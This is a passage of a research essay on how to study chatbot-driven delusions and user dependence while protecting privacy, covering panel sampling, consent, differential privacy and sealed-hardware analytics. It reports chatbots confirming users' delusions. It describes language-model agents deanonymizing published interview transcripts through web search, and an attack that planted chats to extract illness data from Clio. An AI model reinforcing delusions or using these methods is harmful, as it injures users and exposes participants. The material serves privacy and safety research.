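The model seems to overcount more generally. In a hand-checked sample of 560 messages, the majority of human raters rejected 39% of those the model had flagged. They rejected 9 of the 13 flagged for grand significance. The raters often disagreed with one another too, so many of these codes are a matter of judgment.

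The study shows that these exchanges happen and what they look like in detail. Interviews with many of the same people, and journalists' reporting on some of them, support the accounts in the logs. The study can't show how common such spirals are, since the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and then removed logs without delusions. It also has no comparison group, so although all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, many people who chat as much may do the same and come to no harm. Moore and colleagues warn against using their codes to classify logs as delusional.

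Most of the codes concern beliefs and attachment, so the study offers little evidence about value judgments or everyday decisions. Its unit of analysis is also the single message. Eleven of the histories span 11 months to almost three years, but the paper tracks each code only through the next few messages or the rest of a conversation. The researchers could have used these histories to test whether delusional messages became more frequent from month to month.

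### Three severe cases in a panel of 2,000

A random panel would contain very few people like these. If 1 user in 650 is severely affected, as in the earlier example, a panel of 2,000 would include about three, with a 5% chance of including none. If researchers did find three, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 3,200 users to 1 in 230, and they could hardly say what the three had in common. If the panel kept only 37% of its members after a year, as the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues did, only about one case would remain.

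Making the panel larger is expensive. For *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), researchers paid people $6.50 a week to chat with a chatbot built for the study and answer a survey. At that rate, payments would cost $676,000 a year for a panel of 2,000, and about $22 million a year for a panel of 65,000, which is large enough to include 100 severe cases.

A panel that oversamples heavy users needs fewer participants to find the same number of severe cases. Suppose heavy users make up 1% of all users and half of all severe cases. Then about 7.7% of heavy users are severely affected, compared with 0.08% of everyone else. The table compares two ways to choose 2,000 people.

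| | Random sample | 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases expected | 3 | 78 |
| Share of the panel affected | 0.15% | 3.9% |
| Share of all users, after correction | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Standard error of that share | 0.09 points | 0.09 points |

The raw share in the oversampled panel is 25 times too high. To correct it, researchers give each group its true weight, 1% for heavy users and 99% for the rest, but usually only the provider knows those weights.

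The corrected figure is no more precise than the one from the random sample, even with 26 times as many cases. Half of all cases are still among ordinary users, and the panel has only 1,000 of those. It would probably include one severely affected ordinary user or none, and finding one would more than double the estimate. Oversampling gives researchers many more cases to study, but it makes the estimate more precise only if nearly all the cases are heavy users. It also doesn't help find people like Nora, whose four short chats a week would never mark her as a heavy user.

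In a case-control study, researchers start with people who already have the problem and compare them with similar people who don't. A hypothetical study might recruit 100 people from support groups and 200 ordinary users, then check each person's early chats to see whether the assistant had confirmed an unusual belief.

| | Assistant confirmed an unusual belief early on | It did not |
|---|---|---|
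| 100 people with delusions | 60 | 40 |
| 200 people without | 40 | 160 |

The odds of early confirmation are 60 to 40 in the first group and 40 to 160 in the second, so the odds ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.25, or 6. If the researchers had recruited twice as many people with delusions, they would expect odds of 120 to 80 in that group, and the odds ratio would still be 6. For a rare problem, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks.

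The design cannot measure prevalence, because the researchers decided that a third of their sample would have delusions. They would need a figure from elsewhere. If 1 user in 650 is affected overall and 20% of users receive early confirmation, as in the second group, the risk is about 1 in 217 for those users and 1 in 1,300 for the rest.

Case-control studies often rely on faulty memory, since people who have been harmed search their past for causes. Donated logs reduce this problem because users wrote them before anyone knew who would be harmed. The problem could return if one group has deleted more of its chats. The comparison group also needs to resemble the people with delusions in how much they chat and how willing they are to donate. Moore and colleagues have cases but no comparison group, while Sehgal and colleagues have 766 histories from people recruited without regard to delusions.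 Researchers could apply the same codes to both, although the two sets of people volunteered for very different reasons.

### Who joins and who stays

Many people refuse to hand over their chats. In the Prolific study, 2,884 of the people who entered an earlier survey were eligible to donate their ChatGPT history, and 767 (27%) did so and finished the survey. When Sehgal and colleagues later invited these 767 to share their Prolific records as well, 425 agreed. Those who agreed and those who didn't both had a median of about one ChatGPT conversation every four days. This is reassuring about the second request, but the comparison leaves out the 2,117 people who dropped out at the first.

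Selection is stronger when the chats are more intimate. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares 237 Character.AI users who donated their logs with survey participants who did not. People were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer, confided in them more or were single. They were less likely to donate if they used chatbots most intensively or had higher well-being. Some of these differences would make donors look more dependent than the average user, while the shortage of heavy users would make them look less dependent. If severely affected people were half as likely to join as everyone else, a random panel of 2,000 would include one or two of them instead of three, and researchers could not detect the shortfall from the panel.

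Fear of leaks keeps some people from donating data, whoever asks for it. In *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data* (2024), about 13% of participants said they would give nothing to a for-profit organization, and 14% would give nothing to a non-profit. A clinician had already misused one participant's medical data. A university's reputation may therefore not reassure the most cautious people.

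Panels also tend to draw on people who do online tasks for money. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses complete histories from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, so donation can work far beyond the countries that dominate this research. But the volunteers came from Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and were not chosen to match their countries' populations by age, education or region.

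Drop-out then changes the panel over time. The Character.AI survey tended to lose its heaviest users, but among those who returned, heavier early use was associated with nearly twice the odds of still using a chatbot (an odds ratio of 1.95). The people who dropped out were therefore probably the most likely to have kept using one. Donated logs can fill some of this gap, because a person who skips ten surveys but answers the final request can still supply a record of the months between, though logs can't be collected this way from people who never respond again.

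### What changes when people know they are being studied

People may behave differently once they know someone will read their chats. Nora might stop asking about her boyfriend, or ask another assistant instead. Of the 408 Prolific workers, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers collected no logs from those services.

A history exported on the day someone joins avoids this problem, because the person wrote it with no study in mind. Researchers could then collect a second history at the end of the study. A sudden change on the joining date would suggest that people were reacting to being studied.

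The surveys could also change what they are meant to measure. Someone who has to explain every month how she makes decisions may start to make more of them herself, and researchers would then underestimate drift in judgment among people who aren't surveyed. To check this, they could survey part of the panel only at the start and the end.

Keeping people unaware produces more natural data but weaker consent. Sehgal and colleagues requested the chat histories and the Prolific records in separate studies, months apart, so people had no reason to clean up their chats beforehand. The second invitation did not mention that people were invited because of their earlier donation. The consent form said that the researchers might use a coded identifier "to connect your responses to prior research records", but it did not name the chats. A university ethics board approved this. Still, participants have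 an especially strong claim to know what they are choosing when the research is about whether people still make their own choices.

### Consent from people who defer or are in crisis

Someone who lets an assistant make her decisions may also let it decide whether she joins the panel. She could paste the consent form into a chat, ask whether to sign, and do what it suggests. To reduce this risk, researchers could explain the study in conversation, ask her to say in her own words what she is agreeing to, and wait a few days before accepting her answer. They could also start with surveys and ask for her chat logs only after she has seen what taking part involves. But a strict test of independent judgment would exclude the people the panel most needs.

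Consent is harder to establish when participants have delusions. Two of the 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues felt they had to report their discoveries to authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. A person in that state might donate logs as proof that the chatbot is conscious, and so consent because of the false belief under study. Researchers could keep such logs unpublished until the person has recovered and confirmed the decision. Recruiting only people who already see their experience as harmful, as the delusion study did, makes the consent sounder but leaves out everyone who still believes the delusion.

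Researchers who collect logs every month, instead of receiving them a year late, may also come across someone in danger while there is still time to help. They would need a clinician on call, and the consent form would have to say when the team would step in.

### Other people in the logs

A participant can't consent on behalf of the people she writes about. Researchers can't easily ask Nora's boyfriend for his consent, since a letter to him would reveal what she had said about him. The GDPR normally requires researchers to inform people whose data they obtain from someone else, except where informing them would take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the research.

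Participants can remove some of this material themselves. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Character.AI users exported their logs with a browser extension that ran on their own computers and let them cut sensitive passages before uploading. Moore and colleagues used software to replace names, email addresses and phone numbers with invented ones. For studying judgment, replacing these details is better than deleting them. If Ana becomes "Maria" in every chat, a researcher can still see that she stops appearing after week two, which is part of the evidence of drift.

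Neither method hides the boyfriend's identity from people who know the couple. Publicity makes people even easier to identify. *Ethical Interviews in Software Engineering* (2019) warns that identifying someone may be trivial if a publication retells details from a blog or a court case. Some participants in the delusion study had already appeared in prominent news stories, and the paper briefly summarizes each person's case with quotations. Readers who remember the news stories might recognize the participants, and perhaps their families.

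### The interview transcripts that Anthropic published

Participants can sometimes be identified with little effort. In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model found that 24 of them mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for publications matching the project described in each, and Li checked the strongest matches by hand. Li linked six of the 24 interviews to specific publications, some of them dissertations with a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

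A day after the release, Li suggested that Anthropic take the data down and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the description of the dataset but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Participants could reasonably have expected more protection, since the AI interviewer told those in the general workforce interviews that what they shared "won't be personally attributed to you".

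Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, report that another team identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same dataset. Their own search of all 1,250 transcripts found 43 probable matches (3.4%). They generally counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four separate runs. Nobody has confirmed these identities with the participants, and a model can pick the same wrong person repeatedly.

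To measure accuracy, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. With web search, 89 to 97% of the high-confidence identifications from the six strongest setups were correct. The people behind these interviews had unusually public profiles, so the result doesn't give the risk for an average participant, but most of the confident matches in the real transcripts are probably correct. Even after the researchers masked names, 85.3% of a sample of transcripts that at least one setup could identify remained identifiable.

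The Anthropic interviews were single conversations about work. A panel would hold months of chats about each person's private life, along with interviews and survey answers, so its raw text would be much easier to trace to participants. That is a good reason never to publish that text, even with their permission.

### Withdrawal, and copies outside the provider

Under the GDPR, participants can withdraw consent at any time. If Nora withdraws, the researchers can delete their copy of her logs and leave her out of later analyses, but they can't remove her from an average they have already published or recall a public transcript that others have downloaded. They can be honest about these limits by telling participants at the start when each analysis will be frozen, and by showing them any quotation before publishing it. Moore and colleagues don't release their full logs, so less would remain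 public if a participant later withdrew.

Donation also creates a second copy of the chats outside the provider's security, and the exported files may reveal more than people expect. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), in which people obtained their data through their GDPR right of access, reports that the files can include a user's name, phone number and email address, uploaded pictures and the responses they rated. The study required only the conversations and made the rest optional. A panel could go further and have the upload page remove the account details before anything reaches its servers.

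A university's data store may be easier to break into than a large provider's, and it would hold the chat histories of people chosen because they might be vulnerable. It can offer more legal protection, though, because researchers in the United States may hold a certificate of confidentiality for participants' records. The certificate wouldn't cover the provider's original copy, so a court could still demand the same chats from the company.

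## Can change over time be measured without anyone holding readable histories?

If a research team or a provider stores people's chat histories, somebody could read months of one person's chats. Differential privacy limits what the published results reveal about any one person, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the stored chats. On-device processing and sealed hardware can keep staff and researchers from reading the histories while a computer summarizes them.

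### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a provider counts the users who rely heavily on its assistant and adds a small random number to the count before publishing it. Someone who wants to know whether Nora is one of them can only compare how likely the published count would be with and without her data. If the two probabilities are almost equal, that person learns almost nothing about her.

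Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits the difference between those probabilities. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Researchers call ε (epsilon) the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for rare exceptions, such as one in a million, and many procedures set it to zero.

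With ε = 1 and δ = 0, any result is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely with Nora's record as without it. If someone thought there was a 50% chance that her record was in the data, the published figure could raise that to 73% at most. At ε = 0.1 the limit would be 52.5%, and at ε = 10 it would be 99.995%, which guarantees almost no protection.

The formal privacy guarantee holds no matter how much an outsider knows or how many fake records they have added. Systems without such a guarantee are more vulnerable. For example, Annamalai and colleagues extracted information about illnesses from a copy of Clio by planting chats in its input.

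Differential privacy doesn't stop readers from applying general findings to a particular person. If a study finds that people who ask an assistant to make decisions for them every day usually become dependent on it, anyone who knows that Nora does this can suspect that she is dependent, even if she wasn't in the study.

### One conversation or one person

The guarantee of differential privacy depends on what counts as a record. If each conversation is a record, the guarantee limits how much adding or removing one chat can change the results. At ε = 0.5, one of Nora's chats can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

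Removing all 40 of her chats takes 40 such steps, and the factors multiply. The limit for Nora as a person is therefore e^(40 × 0.5) = e^20, or about 485 million. In general, a guarantee of ε per conversation weakens to kε for a person with k conversations, so heavy users have the least protection.

This is a worst case. If Nora mentions her salary in only one chat, the limit of 0.5 still covers it. But a change in her judgment shows up across all 40 chats, so only the limit of 20 covers that. Conversation-level protection is therefore weakest for the pattern that disempowerment researchers want to study.

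To protect Nora as a person, a provider has to use user-level differential privacy, which applies the definition to datasets that differ by all of one user's conversations. An ε of 1 then covers everything she typed, whether she had four chats or 4,000.

### Why a detailed table needs so much noise

Suppose a provider has 1 million users, of whom 1,540 are severely affected, or about 1 in 650. It first reduces each person's history to one yes or no, so that adding or removing a user changes the total by at most 1. It then adds a random number x from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and the density

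(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b).

The scale b is the average size of the noise. When the true total shifts by 1, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b), so a scale of 1/ε satisfies the definition exactly. At ε = 1 the scale is 1 and the noise stays within ±3 in 95% of cases, so the published figure would probably fall between 1,537 and 1,543.

Errors in the ratings would matter far more, since even the earlier three-flag rule would wrongly count about 1,100 people in a million.

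The provider might also want a table of 11 topics by 12 months that shows how many users had a flagged conversation in each topic and month. One person could appear in all 132 cells, so the noise scale would have to be 132. If the 1,540 affected users each appear under one topic a month, spread evenly across topics, each cell contains 140 of them. The noise would be about as large as the count, and about one cell in six would show a negative count. A rise from 140 to 200 users in a single topic over the year could not be distinguished from the noise.

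Noise from a normal distribution works better than Laplace noise when one person can contribute to many cells. With δ at one in a million, its standard deviation would be about 60, compared with about 190 for Laplace noise, but 60 is still too large for a count of 140.

### Limiting what each user contributes

The noise in the table has to be large enough to hide a person who appears in every cell, although hardly anyone does. A provider can reduce it by counting each user in at most c cells, chosen at random, which lowers the noise scale to c/ε.

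In the next table, 90% of affected users each appear in 6 cells over the year, and the other 10% each appear in 66. The averages are still 12 cells per person and 140 people per cell.

| Most cells in which one user counts | Average count per cell | Noise scale at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 132 (no cap) | 140 | 132 |
| 66 | 140 | 66 |
| 12 | 77 | 12 |
| 6 | 70 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

A cap of 66 halves the noise and loses nothing. A cap of 12 reduces the noise enough for trends to become visible, but hides 45% of the flagged entries, all from the heaviest tenth of affected users, who have flagged conversations about many subjects. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) also notes that a tight cap cuts off the part of the data that "may be most anomalous or interesting".

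A badly designed cap on each user's contribution can also hide change. If each user counts under only one topic per month, someone with one flagged topic in January and eight in December looks the same in both months. Dropping a user's entries at random from the whole year would still show the increase, though a smaller one.

Providers can't safely choose the best cap by looking at the data, because the choice can reveal something about the people in it. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google analytics system that aims to set the cap at the 83rd percentile of what people contribute. The paper explains how an attacker could exploit an exact percentile. In Nora's case, the attacker would mix her record with 82 planted records that touch one topic and 17 that touch two. Her value would then be the 83rd of 100, so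 the cap would reveal whether she had one topic or two. Google's system avoids this by adding noise when it estimates the percentile and by making the estimate on a random part of the data that it leaves out of the final counts.

*Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on online advertising, recalculates its cap every day with a similar noisy percentile. A changing cap would be a problem in a study of dependence, because the published counts could rise just because the cap had risen. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) offers ways to choose a cap within a factor of two of the best one when the categories are fixed in advance.

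Caps also require the provider to know which records belong to the same person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* notes that a data holder may therefore have to keep identifiers it could otherwise remove. For example, Anthropic separates rated chats from the user's ID, so it couldn't apply a per-user cap to them afterwards.

Researchers could also cap the number of conversations per user before running a tool that protects single conversations. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes how to select at most b records per user in a very large dataset, even when some records belong to several people. With four conversations per user and ε = 0.5 for each, the guarantee for each person is ε = 2. But four of Nora's 40 chats would show little about how she changed over ten weeks. It's better to summarize all 40 first and let her contribute one answer.

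### How Urania describes chat logs

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a five-step system from Google Research that produces descriptions like Clio's under differential privacy.

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, and another model turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A version of k-means with added noise finds the cluster centers, and each conversation joins the nearest one. The system never publishes which conversation went where.
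3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops the clusters that fall below a minimum.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
5. A model writes a title and a description from the most frequent keywords alone.

Unlike in Clio, the model that writes the description is never given a summary, so it has no private details to leave out. The five-keyword limit caps contributions, and the noise on the keyword counts is proportional to that cap.

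Urania's descriptions lose a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared it with a simplified Clio without formal privacy protection on a public collection of chats. With the weakest privacy setting, Urania produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the topics the other system found. With the strictest, it produced about 300 clusters and covered 8%. Coverage was 91% without any noise, so most of the loss comes from the noise rather than from writing descriptions based on keywords. Even the strictest setting used a total ε of about 5 across all steps.

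One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, and Urania filed it under AI applications and open-source technology. A language model judge preferred Urania's descriptions in 62 to 70% of comparisons, but it gave each system an average score below 1.4 out of 5, so its preference means little.

Urania's differential privacy guarantee covers a single conversation, and Liu and colleagues leave protection for a user's whole history to future work. With a total ε of 5 for one conversation, the bound on privacy loss for a user with 40 conversations would be 200, which is too high to give meaningful protection.

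Google has since used Urania with a far smaller privacy budget. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, sorted 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people generated or edited images into about 800 clusters. They also had a model answer yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation. The limit for a person is that figure multiplied by their number of conversations in the data, which is meaningful for someone with 40 (ε ≤ 1.6) but not for someone with 1,000 (ε ≤ 40).

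Random sampling helps keep the privacy budget small, because an outsider can't tell whether the sample included a given record. If a provider includes each record with a probability of 1%, an analysis that uses ε = 1 on the sample has an ε of about 0.017 for the full data. A provider could get the same benefit per person by picking 1% of its users at random and analyzing all their conversations.

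Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not measure change over time because their data contain no information about users. They couldn't see whether anyone returned to the same topic in a new conversation. They would like to know how people's requests change with experience, but write that their data can't show it. They also couldn't check the model's answers against the conversations, and they treat their results as indications of direction and order, not as precise figures.

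A newer system, Calliope, might be easier to adapt to users. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), who include several of Urania's designers, report that Urania's quality falls quickly when ε is small. Calliope doesn't use embeddings. Instead, a language model proposes topics from noisy keyword counts and then sorts the conversations into them. As ε shrinks, the topics become broader rather than more random. If the noise removes every keyword, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. That is a risk in research on unfamiliar harms, because the list could look sensible without reflecting anything in the users' conversations.

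Calliope's method can protect whole users in principle, but Cohen and colleagues have tested it only with single documents as the unit. It also works on a fixed batch of data, and how to update the topics as new conversations arrive without using up the privacy budget is an open problem. The same problem applies to a study of dependence, because the privacy loss adds up when a provider publishes repeatedly about the same people. For example, twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 use a total of ε = 12 over a year.

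### Summaries computed on the user's device

Differential privacy as described so far relies on the provider to add the noise honestly and keep the original data safe. Users would have to trust the provider less if their own phones or laptops did part of the work. Nora's phone could rate each of her chats, keep the five running totals that give the slope of her ratings, and report once a year whether her reliance had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

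If she doesn't trust the provider even with that answer, her phone can add the noise before sending it. This protects her from everyone but makes the total very inaccurate. Suppose each of the 1 million users' phones adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to its yes or no. The errors partly cancel out, but the error in the total still has a standard deviation of about 1,400. The published count of 1,540 affected users could be off by 2,800, compared with about 3 if the noise were added once to the total. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes simple on-device systems as a choice between excessive noise on each device and trust in an honest provider.

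*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes PAPAYA, a deployed system that avoids that choice by using both techniques. Devices compute on their own data and send a minimal result to sealed hardware, which combines results from many users. Srinivas and colleagues write that poor accuracy, inflexible analysis and an inability to scale had limited earlier on-device systems.

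Judging a conversation is harder for a phone than counting something. Cheu and colleagues point out that small on-device models limit the quality of the results and can slow the device down. Combining results from a million phones doesn't remove an error that all of them make.

If the analysis ran on users' own devices, someone who uses a phone and a laptop might count as two people, each with an incomplete history. The provider would still hold readable histories on its own servers.

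### Sealed hardware that releases only totals

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Outsiders can also verify which program it is running. A provider could use one to link and rate whole histories, and release only totals with random noise added.

Google does something close to this with data from its Recorder app, as Cheu and colleagues describe. The phone encrypts each transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which itself runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Gemma, a small open language model, assigns each transcript a topic, and the system releases only the topic totals, computed with differential privacy. Google publishes the code and records each approved version in a public log, so outsiders can check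 that the phones accept only programs that add noise.

Cheu and colleagues list several limits.

- The sealed hardware may leak information indirectly, through the length of encrypted files, the time a program takes or the pattern in which it uses memory. The system doesn't yet prevent this.
- Uploads have an expiry date, but outsiders can't verify that the system enforces it.
- Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer not to collude with Google.
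- The models are small. The deployed version has 4 billion parameters, and support for much larger ones is still in development.
- Each upload counts as a separate record, so the guarantee weakens for someone who uploads often.

The last limit matters most for measuring change. Google plans to let the system regroup uploads by user and period inside the sealed hardware, using an identifier that only approved programs can read. Until then, an analyst who wants a privacy guarantee per person per week must have each device upload only once a week. In a year-long study, each phone would have to store its own summary and upload once.

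Sealing the data also makes the ratings harder to check, because nobody can read the transcripts. Researchers could test the model on donated chats instead, if those resemble the chats it will rate.

Cheu and colleagues note that Apple and Meta already run some AI features in sealed hardware. If an assistant did all its work and stored all its chats this way, the company would never hold a readable history. If only the analysis were sealed, researchers couldn't read the histories, but others at the company still could.

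### Counts, slopes and rare histories

With these methods, measuring change doesn't have to require more noise than a single count. Before adding noise, a provider can calculate each person's slope and put that person in one of five groups, from "fell sharply" to "rose sharply". Nora's ten weeks would add 1 to one group's count. The table shows what a provider could publish about 1 million users at a total ε of 1, with protection for each user and Laplace noise.

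| Published result | Most that one user can change | 95% range of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users in each slope group | 1 | ±3 users |
| Average weekly slope, with each person's slope limited to ±10 points | 10 points in the sum | ±0.00003 points |
| Number of affected users in each of 12 months | 12 | ±36 users |
| Number of affected users by topic and month | 132 | ±395 users |

The limit on slopes adds a bias, because a 20-point weekly rise in a person's share of flagged chats counts as a 10-point rise.

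Comparisons between groups also work well with the added noise. A provider could compare people who use an assistant's memory feature with people who have turned it off. Each person is in only one group, so the provider can use the full privacy budget for each group. If 77 of 10,000 memory users were affected, the privacy noise in that count would be ±3, while ordinary chance variation would be about ±17.

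Such figures depend on the researchers choosing the categories in advance. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. Its system sorts conversations into categories that fit the analyst's questions, then publishes an artificial table with similar statistics to the real one. Given only the published results for WildChat chats at ε = 1, a language model answered 63% of factual questions correctly with SHIP's table and 6% with Urania's descriptions. The comparison favors SHIP because Urania is meant for open exploration and SHIP's categories were organized in the same way as the reference answers. The privacy protection again applies to individual records rather than users.

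SHIP failed when Chen and colleagues used it to tabulate the paths people took through topics within a conversation. Even at ε = 10, the table showed too many short paths and failed to recover the long ones. Each complete path was a separate category, and most long paths were rare. This problem would be worse for user trajectories, because with 11 topics and one main topic per month, there are about 3 trillion possible paths through a year, so nearly every user's would be unique.

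Differential privacy removes rare categories by design, because the mere appearance of a category can reveal that somebody belongs to it. A system that finds its categories in the data therefore publishes only those with enough people. By the formula that Liu and colleagues use, at ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, a category needs roughly 14 people if each person can belong to only one category. If each person can belong to 132, it needs more than 1,700, more than all the affected users in the example.

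A description such as "stopped mentioning her friend in week three and stopped giving her own opinion in week six" would never appear, because it may fit only Nora. A provider could publish how many people stopped mentioning their friends, but only if a researcher had thought to ask. Moore and colleagues developed their codes for delusional conversations by reading the logs of people who had been harmed. A provider could count those codes across millions of users without reading anyone's chats, but it couldn't have discovered them that way.
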